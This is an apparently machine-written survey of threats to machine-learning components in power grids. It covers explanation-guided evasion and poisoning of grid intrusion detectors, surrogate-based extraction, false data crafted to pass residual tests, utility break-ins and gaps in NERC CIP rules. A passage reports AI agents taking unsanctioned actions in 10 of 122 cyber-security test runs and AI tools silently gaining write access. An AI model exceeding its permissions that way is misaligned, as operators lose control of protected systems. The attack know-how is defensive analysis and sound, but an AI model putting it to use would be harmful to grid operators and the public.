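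An explanation tool estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. One widely used tool, SHAP, considers every combination of the other inputs and takes a weighted average of how much the output changes when the input is added. For a linear model with independent inputs, this gives

contribution of input i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ)

The earlier classifier with two measurements raised an alarm when 3x₁ + 4x₂ exceeded a limit. Suppose an operator's screen shows that x₁ contributed 6 to this sum when x₁ was 2 above its average. Anyone who can see the screen and knows the average can divide 6 by 2 and recover the weight, 3. Each explanation of a neural network's output reveals less about the model, because the contributions can change completely from one input to the next.

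*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation by Sánchez Collado (2026) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tests what attackers can do with explanation tools. One experiment targeted a set of intrusion detectors for Modbus, a common industrial protocol. An attacker with full knowledge altered the two of six message features that SHAP, an explanation tool, ranked as most influential. In one detector, which takes a vote among many decision trees, the detection rate fell from 95% to 1% for denial-of-service attacks but rose from 89% to 100% for attacks that modify data. When Sánchez Collado altered each possible pair of features by the same amount, the pair that SHAP ranked highest did the most damage. The experiment changed the numbers that the detectors receive, not real network messages, so an attacker might not be able to produce the same changes on a live network.

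Other experiments poisoned training data, using explanation tools to choose which values to alter. One target was a classifier that recognises 17 types of waveform from 640 values per signal. Adding noise to 160 values chosen at random cut its accuracy from 98% to 69%. Choosing the values with LIME cut it to 39%, and with LRP to 48%. Choosing them with SHAP cut it only to 80%, a smaller drop than with random choice.

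An attacker may instead want the classifier to label disturbances as normal. Random noise caused 1,063 of these errors on average, more than any version guided by explanations. Sánchez Collado claims that guided attacks are stealthier. Altering only the 43 values that SHAP and LRP both ranked highly raised the errors from 26 to an average of 276, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. However, the reported spread between runs, ±372, is larger than that average. The study also did not test altering 43 randomly chosen values, which might have been just as stealthy.

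The evidence is cleaner for a detector that monitors digitised current and voltage measurements in a substation. It misclassified 81 attacks as normal traffic before any poisoning, 97 after random poisoning of eight features, and 194 after poisoning of eight features selected using SHAP. The effect seems fragile, though, because the number stayed near 80 when the features came from the merged lists of two tools. A detector for supervisory messages misclassified no attacks as normal traffic in any version of the test.

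The dissertation's extraction experiment targets a detector for Siemens industrial traffic. The attacker cannot see the detector's outputs, but infers them from staff reactions, such as restarting a server. An insider tells them which features the detector uses. They train a surrogate, run explanation tools on it, and use the results to choose which harmless messages to add while the utility is collecting training data. Increasing the chosen feature by up to 5% cut the detector's accuracy from 99% to 68%. A detector that labelled everything an attack would score about 62% on the full dataset.

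This experiment doesn't support Sánchez Collado's conclusion that explanations speed up model extraction, because the attacker ran the explanation tools only after building the surrogate. The dissertation also doesn't report how closely the surrogate matched the detector, or how well the poisoning would have worked without explanations.

In all of these experiments, the attacker ran the explanation tools on the target model or on a surrogate, so removing explanations from the operators' screens would not have stopped any of the attacks. The displayed explanations create a separate risk because they could leak information to people who can see them but do not have the model, such as an outside auditor or an integrator's employee. The linear example shows that this leak could be serious, but the experiments do not measure it.

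The operational case for explanations is strong, because an operator with a minute to decide whether to trust a label can check it faster if the screen shows which PMUs it depends on. Explanations also help developers find faults. The Siemens-traffic detector relied heavily on a routine read request that had little to do with attacks, and its developers could have used the same tools to find this before an attacker did. A utility could therefore use full explanations during development and show operators only the names of the most influential sensors. Sánchez Collado leaves tests of limited or deliberately blurred explanations to future work.

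### Grid knowledge from public maps

An attacker who wants to build false data of the form a = Hc can find part of the grid's layout in OpenStreetMap, a public map that anyone can edit. Volunteers record pylons, substations and power plants there.

*Modelling the High-Voltage Grid Using Open Data for Europe and Beyond* (2024) used this map to build a model of Europe's transmission grid. The model largely agreed with the inventory kept by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, although it overestimated the length of Sweden's lines. For each region, the researchers multiplied line capacity by length and compared the total with one derived from ENTSO-E's map. The correlation was 0.95, but a regional total can be right even if the model connects some lines to the wrong substations.

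*Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) turns the same kind of map into a model that can calculate power flows, using government statistics but no protected documents. It lists four gaps in the map:

- It has no line impedances or thermal ratings.
- Several circuits on the same route appear as one line.
- About 15% to 30% of US lines have no recorded voltage.
- It has no data on demand or cost.

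A modeller can fill some gaps with typical values, and the three-meter example shows how much the errors might matter to an attacker. The meters should read x, x and 2x, and ordinary noise left a residual of 0.09. Suppose the third meter reads 2x because it measures two identical circuits on one route. An attacker who sees a single line on the map would expect the third meter to read x, and would add 0.5 to all three readings. The residual would rise to 0.35, which the bad data test would probably catch. An attacker who knew about both circuits but underestimated the third meter's response by 10% would add 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The residual would be only 0.14, which might well pass the test.

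The map also does not show where the meters are or which breakers are open today. An attacker who can read some sensors might fill part of this gap, since Islam and colleagues' attack learned how readings vary together without any map. Utilities cannot hide their pylons, but they can measure how much the public map helps an attacker. A utility could use an open model of its own grid to prepare false data, then simulate how much of it passes the residual test. This would replace the usual assumption that the attacker knows H with a measured result.

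### Defences and access to queries

Three common proposals for limiting what attackers can learn from a model are to restrict queries, make outputs coarser and train with differential privacy. None of the grid experiments described here tested any of them, so there is no measured loss of accuracy to report.

Coarser outputs may reduce accuracy only slightly. Rounding a forecast of about 40,000 megawatts to the nearest 100 megawatts adds an error of at most 50 megawatts, or about 0.125%. Rounding would hide the effect of very small changes to an input, but an attacker could make larger changes. Query limits do not hinder an attacker who trains a surrogate model on public data.

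Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models, it requires that

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%.

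How much privacy a defence provides depends on what counts as a record. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes attacks on single records from attacks on everything that one user contributed. In the Irish experiment, protecting each half-hourly reading would not necessarily hide that someone lives alone, because the household's whole record reflects it. Protecting that entire record would leave the household's personal forecaster with almost nothing to learn. A regional forecaster could protect each customer with less loss of accuracy, because it learns from many customers. Aly and colleagues suggest differential privacy as future work.

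Sánchez Collado tested a moving target defence on the Modbus detectors. It randomly changes the device address for each connection so that detectors cannot rely on the address. The decision-tree detector's accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, but that of a detector trained without labelled attacks fell from 87% to 47%. The defence also gave little protection against deliberate evasion. The decision-tree detector's accuracy was only 13% on inputs an attacker had designed to fool it.

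Models open to outside queries are uncommon in critical infrastructure, as Sánchez Collado notes, and *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* acknowledges that utilities often run forecasters on secure platforms. Someone reading a published forecast sees the model's output but cannot choose its inputs. Those who can are mostly control-centre staff, the vendor's support engineers and anyone who has stolen their passwords. A utility that logs queries should therefore look for unusual use of authorised accounts, such as a support login that sends hundreds of nearly identical inputs overnight.

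## Recorded incidents at utilities and their suppliers

These experiments give the attacker readings, model weights or write access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. Incident records show how people have obtained such things from utilities and their suppliers. The records do not show how a learned component behaves under attack, because no public report appears to document an attack on one in a grid control centre.

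### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

An attack becomes public only if someone notices the wrong output, recognises it as an attack and agrees to disclose it. If a poisoned forecasting model underestimates demand on a cold evening, the result looks much like an ordinary forecasting error. Attacks on detectors may be even harder to notice. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes how an attacker could falsify data to hide an attack from a learned detector, which would leave operators with no alarm to investigate.

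Utilities also tend not to discuss break-ins publicly. In 2023 the FBI told Nick Lawler, who manages a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that Chinese hackers had broken into about 200 organisations, including his. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* reports that no other utility would talk to *60 Minutes* about such a break-in.

As an invented example, suppose staff notice 30% of attacks on learned components, trace half of those to an attacker and publish a tenth of the ones they trace. Only 1.5% of attacks would then become public. The chance of finding no public report would be 86% if there had been ten attacks, and about 1% if there had been 300. The lack of public reports is therefore some evidence against a large number of attacks, but almost none against a handful.

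### Utility data on contractors' computers

The best-documented leak through a supplier appears in a penalty notice from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2018), which enforces reliability standards. An independent security researcher told a utility in western North America that some of its data were on the open internet. A contractor trained in the utility's rules had copied the data from the utility's network to its own without permission. For 70 days, anyone could read part of the copy without a password.

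The exposed part held more than 30,000 asset records, with network addresses and server names, as well as usernames and encoded passwords. Some records concerned the SCADA system and the access-control systems in the utility's control centres and substations. An outsider could have used the records to plan a break-in, but would still have had to get past three firewalls to reach the most critical equipment.

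Nobody knows for certain whether anyone besides the researcher took the data. The contractor's logs showed connections from unknown addresses. These connections were short, and the logs recorded only the researcher running commands to view and download data, but the logs were not detailed enough to rule out another download. The utility carried out three forensic analyses to verify that only the researcher had accessed the data, but the regional regulator concluded that it could not confirm this. The regulator also found that the utility had not at first disclosed every type of data exposed. The utility agreed to pay $2.7 million without admitting or denying the violations, and NERC withheld the utility's name.

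The records in this case were real, but the utility had not classified them as protected because they sat on a pre-production server, which developers use before a system goes into service. The case matters for learned components because a vendor that trains a disturbance classifier also works on a copy of real records, outside the systems that the utility guards most closely.

After the leak, the utility removed vendors' access to the database. A utility employee now copies out the source code, sends it to the developer and loads the new version. A vendor that trains a model needs data as well as code. A similar procedure would limit what the vendor receives, but it would still hold a copy.

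Engineering firms hold more knowledge of the grid than the contractor in NERC's case exposed. *Hackers stole data from multiple electric utilities in recent ransomware attack* (Dissent, 2022) relays a CNN report, based on a memo describing the theft, of an attack on Sargent & Lundy in October 2022. The firm has designed more than 900 power stations and thousands of miles of power systems. A firm like this may hold a client's network model, which would give a thief much of the table H.

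The evidence for a more recent theft is weaker. ITPro's *Hacker offering US engineering firm data online after alleged breach* reported that a seller claimed to have taken 892 files, about 139 gigabytes, from Pickett and Associates, a firm that designs and surveys power lines. The files supposedly covered three large US utilities. The seller wanted 6.5 bitcoin, a little under $600,000. According to TechRadar's *Hackers claim breach of engineering firm, offer sale of info*, the seller listed more than 800 laser scans and full coverage of transmission line corridors. Today's General Counsel's *Cyber-Crook Claims Data Was Stolen From Major Utilities* noted on 9 January 2026 that nobody had independently confirmed the claims.

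If the scans are genuine, they could show how many circuits share a route. Public maps lack this detail, which is why the attacker in the three-meter example went wrong. A laser scan can show each conductor and the spacing between conductors, which helps an engineer estimate a line's impedance. It can't show which breakers are open today or where the utility's meters are.

### Outsiders who stayed for months

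On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They had been inside the companies' networks for about six months and used stolen logins and the companies' own remote-access tools. They also overwrote the firmware of communication devices at substations so that staff could not easily restore power from the control room.

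These intruders could see the operators' screens and send commands to the breakers. If the companies had used a learned component, the intruders could probably have reached its live inputs too, but they would have gained little by attacking it because they could already open breakers. A threat model that gives an outsider this much access should therefore include a reason for attacking the learned component. One possible reason is concealment, since a blackout is obvious at once, while a biased forecast might raise costs for weeks before anyone investigated.

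The intruders at Littleton caused no outage. US authorities attribute the break-in to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, although China denies hacking US infrastructure. The intruders got in through a firewall with a known flaw. Lyons, who interviewed Lawler for The Register, reports that the manufacturer had released a fix in December 2022, but the supplier that managed the utility's network had not installed it by August 2023.

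SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* dates the break-in to February 2023 and its discovery to just before Thanksgiving that November, slightly under 300 days later. The headline's figure makes sense only if it includes the following weeks, when federal officials asked Lawler to leave the hole open so that they could watch the intruders. The intruders had gone by about a week before Christmas.

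The accounts disagree on how far the intruders got:

- Lawler told Lyons that they accessed servers but compromised nothing related to the substation or engineering.
- Dragos, a security firm that sells monitoring to the utility, found them moving between computers "close to the utility's OT", meaning its control equipment. It also lists the mixing of office and control traffic on one network among the utility's problems.
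- The American Public Power Association, which also interviewed Lawler, describes a flat network in which anyone with administrator credentials could reach everything.
- MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack* summarises a magazine article which credits the division of the network into separate segments with keeping the intruders out of the control equipment.

The last two accounts cannot both be right about the whole network, since one describes it as flat and the other as segmented. The association's version is better supported, because it comes from the manager and explains why the utility rebuilt the network from scratch. Something other than segmentation, such as the intruders' own decision to wait, may have kept them out of the control equipment.

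It is also unclear what the hackers took. Dragos told SecurityWeek that they were collecting data on control systems and aiming to steal operating procedures and information about the grid's layout. Tim Haugh, a former head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told CBS News that the hackers try to gain access and then lie dormant, without spending more time collecting intelligence, though he may have been describing the wider campaign.

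The length of the Littleton intrusion supports the assumption that an attacker could collect the roughly 255 days of readings on which Islam and colleagues trained their attack. An intruder with access to live measurements at a utility like Littleton could have recorded that much before anyone called the FBI. There is no report that these intruders did so, and a small distribution utility's readings would reveal little about the transmission grid.

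According to CBS News, the intruders installed no malware and used stolen logins to pass as a legitimate employee. Even so, Dragos spotted unusual traffic to China once its sensors were in place.

Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, told McDonnell (2026) in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the country had avoided a large-scale breach of the grid, but that hackers had probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure. This is his judgement, and he gave no count that others could check.

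### Suppliers with a way in

In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the US company SolarWinds. SolarWinds signed the updates and distributed them to customers, up to 18,000 of whom installed them. Officials said the intruders went on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

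The customers' signature checks worked as designed, but they could show only who had released the update, and a signature on a model file has the same limit. The intruders exploited fewer than 1% of the customers they could have reached, so a supplier compromise can leave a utility exposed for months without any visible effect. They could have used an infected Orion server at a utility to reach the computers it monitored. If the utility used Orion on its control-centre network, those computers might have included the server that hosts a learned component.

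Solar inverters convert a solar panel's direct current to the grid's alternating current, and manufacturers often keep a remote connection to them to install updates and diagnose faults. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. Its two unnamed sources did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and nobody has publicly established that an attack took place.

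Whether or not the undocumented devices exist, the authorised connection already lets a manufacturer's employee read output from many sites and change settings or firmware. In a threat model, this employee is a supplier insider who could distort the live data behind a solar forecast without touching the forecasting model. An undocumented device would matter mainly because it would make the connection harder for the utility to monitor or cut off.

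### What the insider figures count

MRO's *Malicious Insider Threat* gives two sets of figures for all sectors of the economy. In the first set, unintentional mistakes accounted for 65% of insider incidents in 2024, and malicious actions contributed to 31%. In the second, malicious insider threats fell from about 8% in 2023 to 6% in 2024. MRO names no source for either set, so readers cannot trace the figures or check what counted as an incident.

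The two sets must use different totals. The 31% is a share of insider incidents, while the 6% is probably a share of all security incidents or breaches. If both come from the same data, insiders of every kind caused about 19% of the total (6% ÷ 0.31).

The drop from 8% to 6% doesn't necessarily mean that fewer incidents involved malicious insiders. If the total rose from 10,000 incidents to 14,000, for example, the number involving a malicious insider would have risen from 800 to 840.

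These figures don't give the probability that a utility's own staff, or its suppliers' staff, will attack it. They also leave out insiders who were never caught. MRO notes that technical signs usually appear only after an insider has begun the attack. It rates insider risk as high on the advice of security experts in its region, who pointed to the access an insider might have to control systems.

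MRO also lists two other cases. In early 2024, an employee at a nuclear plant in Ontario posted online about the plant's security vulnerabilities and was charged under a law against passing protected information to foreign entities or terrorist groups. The employee apparently shared knowledge without altering anything. In the second case, an infrastructure engineer at an industrial company locked systems, deleted backups, changed passwords and demanded $750,000. An engineer with the same privileges at a utility could probably copy or replace a model file. Neither case involved a grid control centre or a machine learning component.

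### Attacks on controllers and a power plant in 2026

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned about attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run industrial equipment. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who use AI to write scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and program. The attackers look for internet-reachable controllers with outdated software or weak passwords. Energy is among the six sectors they target most.

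The agencies do not attribute the activity to any country or group. They judge it to be reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, and report no outages caused by it. Siemens refers to a "potential" active threat, while the agencies say the threat is not theoretical.

Such an attacker starts in much the same position as the outsider on one substation link in the event-classifier example. They can alter readings from the equipment one controller serves, but not from the rest of the grid. Unlike that outsider, they could reach several sites with little extra effort, because scripts written for one model of controller may work on many exposed units.

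The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with other agencies in April and updated in July, attributes an earlier campaign that did cause harm to actors affiliated with Iran. According to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, they interfered with controllers' project files and manipulated data on operators' displays, causing disruption and financial losses. The campaign affected several sectors, including energy.

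These false displays are the closest of the recorded cases to false data injection, but their effect depends on where the data is falsified. A number falsified only on the screen misleads the operator but doesn't change the input to a learned component. If the controller itself sent the false number, it would mislead the operator and corrupt the component's input.

In Britain, energy minister Michael Shanks has confirmed that a cyber incident affected a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, citing unnamed sources in The Telegraph, reports that suspected Iranian hackers shut the plant for four days in July 2026, with no noticeable effect on the national supply. It is not publicly known how the hackers got in, or whether they stopped the plant themselves or its operators shut it as a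 precaution.

Investigators can publish detailed reports on an attack and still disagree about who carried it out. After an attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that some reports pointed to a group within Russia's FSB security service, while others blamed military intelligence for the destructive part. Defenders can plan without resolving this, because a threat model depends on the attackers' access and skills, which investigators can often reconstruct without knowing who the attackers worked for.

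### What each attacker could reach

None of these accounts mentions a machine learning component, so the last column is an inference about what an attacker could have reached if there had been one.

| Case | Could read | Could write | Learned component's data within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's exposed server (penalty in 2018) | Asset records, network addresses, encoded passwords | Nothing directly | No, but a training archive could leak in the same way |
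| Sargent & Lundy, 2022 | Data from utility projects | The firm's own files, if the ransomware encrypted them | Probably only grid knowledge |
| Pickett and Associates (unconfirmed) | Laser scans of line routes | Nothing known | Grid knowledge only |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Operators' screens and internal networks | Breaker commands and device firmware | Yes, including live inputs |
| Littleton, 2023 | Servers, perhaps data on control systems | Unclear, but administrator logins would have allowed changes | An archive on an ordinary server; live inputs uncertain |
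| SolarWinds, 2020 | Data on the infected servers and perhaps on computers they monitored | Software on those servers | Possibly the weights and archive |
| Inverter manufacturer's remote connection (no confirmed attack) | Output and settings at many sites | Settings and firmware | Live inputs to a solar forecaster |
| Nuclear plant employee, 2024 | Information about security weaknesses | Nothing known | Unknown |
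| Engineer who demanded a ransom | Company servers | Passwords, backups and system access | Yes, if the model ran on those servers |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Memory, configuration and program | The same | Live inputs from the equipment served |
| Iranian-affiliated campaign, 2026 | Controllers' project files | Project files and operators' displays | Perhaps live inputs |
| British generator, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

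No case clearly combines model knowledge, grid knowledge and write access. The engineering firms' files would give an attacker grid knowledge but no way to alter a measurement. Attackers who reach exposed controllers can alter measurements but may know little about the surrounding grid. The attackers in Ukraine had broad write access and months to study the network, and they used that access to control the breakers directly. These cases make each of the three assumptions in published threat models more plausible on its own than the common assumption that one attacker has all three capabilities.

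### AI systems that find software flaws

AI may be making it easier for outsiders to break in. The trade magazine POWER describes Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially shared only with selected partners. Anthropic claims that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system often used for firewalls. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine.

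Most of POWER's evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners, several of which sell security products. The flaws were in general-purpose software, and POWER infers that ageing grid software is at least as vulnerable. This is reasonable because grid software often runs on ordinary operating systems and utilities can take months or years to install a fix. Some updates require a planned outage and the vendor's help.

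Verizon (2026) found in industry-wide data that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, making this the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of its annual report. The data are from 2025, so exploiting flaws was already common before Mythos Preview and later systems arrived, and the figures do not measure those systems' effect.

The recorded break-ins also took less ingenuity than finding a new flaw. Littleton's firewall lacked a fix that had been available for months, and the Siemens campaign relies on known flaws and weak passwords. The NSA and its partner agencies say that AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to write working attack scripts. In the near term, AI may therefore let more people exploit old flaws quickly, which a utility can counter by installing fixes and taking controllers off the internet. Defenders can use the same AI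 systems, some of which also write fixes, but someone still has to install those fixes at the substation.

In a threat model, these tools change the outsider's resources and chance of gaining access. They do not directly reveal a grid's current topology or a detector's weights, though a successful break-in might. In the earlier example with nine sensor sites, if AI tools doubled the chance of access from 5% to 10%, the chance of false readings getting through would rise from about 4% to about 8%. The utility would have to halve the evasion rate, from 82% to 41%, to bring that chance back to about 4% through secrecy alone.

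## Rules, audits and expert opinion on which attackers to plan for

A utility can't determine from incident records how likely each kind of attacker is, so it also relies on rules and expert judgement to decide which ones to plan for. In North America the main rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. NERC writes and enforces them, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, approves them and conducts some audits itself. The standards list controls, not attackers, but each control works only against certain kinds of attacker, so the list shows which ones a compliant utility has prepared for.

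### Which learned components the standards cover

Utilities use the CIP-002 standard to rate their computer systems as high, medium or low impact. A system qualifies only if its failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. The event classifier probably meets that test, because operators act on its label in the first minute after a disturbance. A day-ahead load forecaster probably does not, although a bad forecast could leave the grid short of reserve the next evening. The forecaster may still get much of the same protection if it shares a protected network with a system that qualifies.

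The standards don't cover most local distribution networks, which is where researchers tested the backdoored solar forecasts and the hidden faults on a 123-bus feeder. They also apply only to the grid's owners and operators, not their suppliers, so NERC could fine a utility for failing to check a vendor's update but could not fine the vendor for tampering with it.

FERC (2026) describes the standards as results-based, meaning they do not prescribe a technology or method. They contain no requirements specific to model weights or training data. Each utility has to decide whether a weights file is software, ordinary data or sensitive information about a system, and that choice determines which controls apply.

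FERC approved 11 updated standards in March 2026, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. The update mainly accommodates virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. FERC says the approval took effect on 26 May, but the 2026 audits still applied older versions, which are described below.

### A vendor's engineer under four standards

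The engineer who trains the event classifier at a software vendor could plant a backdoor before delivery. If the utility has rated the classifier high impact, the strictest requirements apply.

CIP-004 requires a utility to train people, confirm their identity and check seven years of their criminal history before giving them electronic access or unescorted physical access. The utility must grant access according to need, review it regularly and cut off remote access within 24 hours of a dismissal. These rules also apply to vendor staff who log in to the utility's systems. The vendor's engineer might never log in, because the whole job can be done at the vendor's office with a copy of the utility's data. If the utility has classed those data as protected, it must authorise the engineer's access and later withdraw it, but CIP-004 requires no background check for access to information alone.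 The engineer would also keep any copy made before access was withdrawn.

CIP-010 requires a utility to keep a baseline for each system, recording its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must approve any change to the baseline and, for high-impact systems, test the change before it goes live. New model weights would trigger this process if they came inside a numbered software release, but might not if they came in a separate data file or if the model ran on the vendor's servers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a post by a compliance consultancy for utilities, warns that an update on the vendor's servers can alter the recommendation on an operator's screen without entering the utility's change process.

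Even when the process applies, the required tests check whether the new release has damaged security controls, for example by opening a network port or switching off a log. Nobody has to test whether the classifier still recognises a loss of generation.

CIP-010 also requires the utility to verify the source and integrity of new software when the supplier provides a way to do so. The requirement covers operating systems, patches, and commercial or open-source programs, but not custom software. A classifier that a vendor trained for one utility could well count as custom software.

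CIP-011 covers information that someone could use to gain access to a protected computer system or threaten its security. The utility must identify this information, keep it confidential and prevent anyone from recovering it from discarded equipment. Collections of network addresses qualify, so the contractor's exposed server in NERC's 2018 case held the kind of information the standard is meant to protect. The weights of an attack detector arguably qualify too, because they help an intruder evade the detector. It is less clear whether an archive of past disturbances qualifies, because it describes the grid and not the computers. Yet the experiments with surrogate models suggest that it could be the most useful thing an attacker takes.

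The standard protects only confidentiality, so it does not cover an insider who edits the training archive without leaking it. A separate standard, CIP-012, protects real-time data travelling between control centres, but not data on the link from a substation, where the outsider in the event-classifier example broke in.

CIP-013 covers purchasing. The utility needs a plan for assessing the risks of a vendor's products, and its purchasing process must address six subjects:

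- the vendor's reports of security incidents
- joint responses to those incidents
- notice when a vendor employee should lose access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks on the integrity and authenticity of software and patches
- controls on the vendor's remote access

This covers custom software, which fills part of the gap in CIP-010. However, the standard explicitly excludes the actual terms of the contract and the vendor's performance under it. A utility can therefore comply by asking for the right clauses, even if it doesn't get them. An insider in procurement could also favour a weaker product without breaching the plan, as long as the paperwork showed an assessment.

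| Standard | Model weights | Training data | Vendor updates | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-004 | Access controls if the file is on a covered system | Access controls if the utility classes the data as protected | Vetting of vendor staff who log in | Vendor staff who never log in |
| CIP-010 | Change control if the weights count as software | No specific requirement | Approval, security tests and some source checks | Wrong outputs; models on a vendor's servers |
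| CIP-011 | Confidentiality if the weights would help an attacker | Confidentiality, on the same condition | No specific requirement | Tampering |
| CIP-013 | Integrity checks if supplied as software | No specific requirement | Integrity checks and control of remote access | Tampering before the vendor signs the file |

These controls address three kinds of attacker: an outsider who breaks in or steals a password, a disloyal employee with a login, and an outsider who hijacks an honest vendor's delivery. They treat the vendor mostly as a point where flaws and intruders may enter. A vendor's engineer who builds a backdoor into a correctly signed release would pass every check in the table. No auditor will ask for protection against that engineer, so a utility that wants it has to add its own measures, such as retraining on data it controls.

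### What FERC's auditors found in 2026

On 13 October 2026, FERC published its staff's lessons from the CIP audits of several US entities in the year to 30 September. Most of what the auditors examined met the mandatory requirements. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* sets out three lessons, two of which are relevant to machine-learning components.

Auditors found that AI tools were increasingly embedded in networks subject to the CIP standards. The tools were generally under control, but utilities differed in how they managed the access these tools give to protected systems and information. The staff linked access management to the parts of CIP-004 that cover granting, reviewing and revoking access.

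Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* notes that FERC's examples of "super intelligence tools" are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The finding is therefore about general-purpose assistants. It is weak evidence about forecasters or disturbance classifiers, which utilities usually obtain and install in a different way.

An assistant creates a problem that a forecaster does not, because it may act with its user's permissions. CIP-004 was written for people, and its criminal-history checks cannot be applied to a program. Ampyx Cyber argues that approval also goes out of date quickly. If a vendor switches on a feature, someone connects a new data source, or a service account gains permissions, a tool approved to read documents can gain write access and submit changes without a new decision by the utility. The consultancy sells compliance services and so benefits from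 utilities' concern, but the mechanism is plausible, and a utility can check for it by comparing a tool's permissions before and after each update.

The tool may also exceed its limits without an attacker. Ampyx Cyber cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber-security test runs. None of those runs involved a utility, and agents tested on attack skills are more likely to behave this way than agents summarising alarms. The results still support part of Beebe and Chang's argument that organisations should scrutinise trusted technology as well as trusted people.

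The lesson about control matters more for the grid. In two cases, a single control centre monitored and controlled power plants for several registered operators. A parent company not registered with NERC ran one centre, and a shared contractor ran the other. Each operator had rated its own systems low impact and had no process for considering the combined generation, which met the criteria for medium impact.

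A generation control centre is rated medium impact when it controls 1,500 megawatts in one interconnection. Suppose that five operators with 400 megawatts each hire the same contractor. Each operator is far below the threshold, but the contractor controls 2,000 megawatts in total. The four standards discussed above apply to high- and medium-impact systems, so a system rated low impact gets almost none of their protection. A contractor's employee who tampered with a shared forecasting or dispatch tool could affect all five fleets, and no client could see the full exposure from its own records.

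Ampyx Cyber acknowledges that FERC did not attribute these errors to AI, but the errors show how far an insider at a supplier could reach into a real control arrangement. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) had raised similar concerns a year earlier. Its lessons included due diligence on third parties and, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025), the need to count small distributed generators when rating a control centre.

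Low-impact systems will gain some protection from another standard FERC approved in March 2026, CIP-003-11. According to T&D World, it adds password requirements for remote users and requires utilities to detect intrusions. Both measures would hinder an outsider with a stolen login but would do little about the contractor's staff, whose logins are genuine.

FERC's audits are not public, and the 2025 report states that its contents do not bind the Commission. The auditors looked for compliance gaps and did not count attacks. They found two shared control centres among several audited entities, which shows that the problem exists, but the sample is too small and selective to estimate how many other utilities have it.

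### Advice that does name attacks on AI

The US Department of Energy's 2024 assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure goes further than the standards. It divides the risks into four groups: unintended failures, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. Separating supply chain compromise from attacks on AI systems is useful because a utility would look for a corrupted vendor and a poisoned sensor feed in different places. However, the categories are too broad to serve as threat models because they do not specify what the attacker knows and can alter.

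On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks particular to AI, decide whether a task needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and safe fallbacks. They also ask operators to press vendors about AI built into their products.

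The dangers CISA puts first include model drift and AI that bypasses safety processes. Drift happens without an attacker when the grid changes and the model isn't updated. Monitoring for drift would also catch crude poisoning, which lowers accuracy in much the same way, but not a well-made backdoor. A utility that follows CISA's advice is therefore better prepared for accidents and clumsy attackers than for a careful insider at a supplier.

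NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. Like the joint principles, it is advice, so an auditor cannot penalise a utility for ignoring it.

FERC has also considered wrongdoing by the company that uses the model. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) summarises the guidance on AI in energy trading that FERC's enforcement office published on 19 November 2026. The main concern is market manipulation, and a firm cannot escape blame by arguing that its AI chose the trades. FERC recommends testing AI-generated strategies against past data and auditing them, partly to find manipulative inputs.

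The guidance is for traders, but it suggests financial gain as a motive, which research on control centres tends to overlook. A false demand forecast can move prices as well as endanger supply, so someone with a financial position could profit from an error too small for operators to treat as an emergency.

### Europe's definition of a safety component

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on some learned components. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. An amending law delayed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force.

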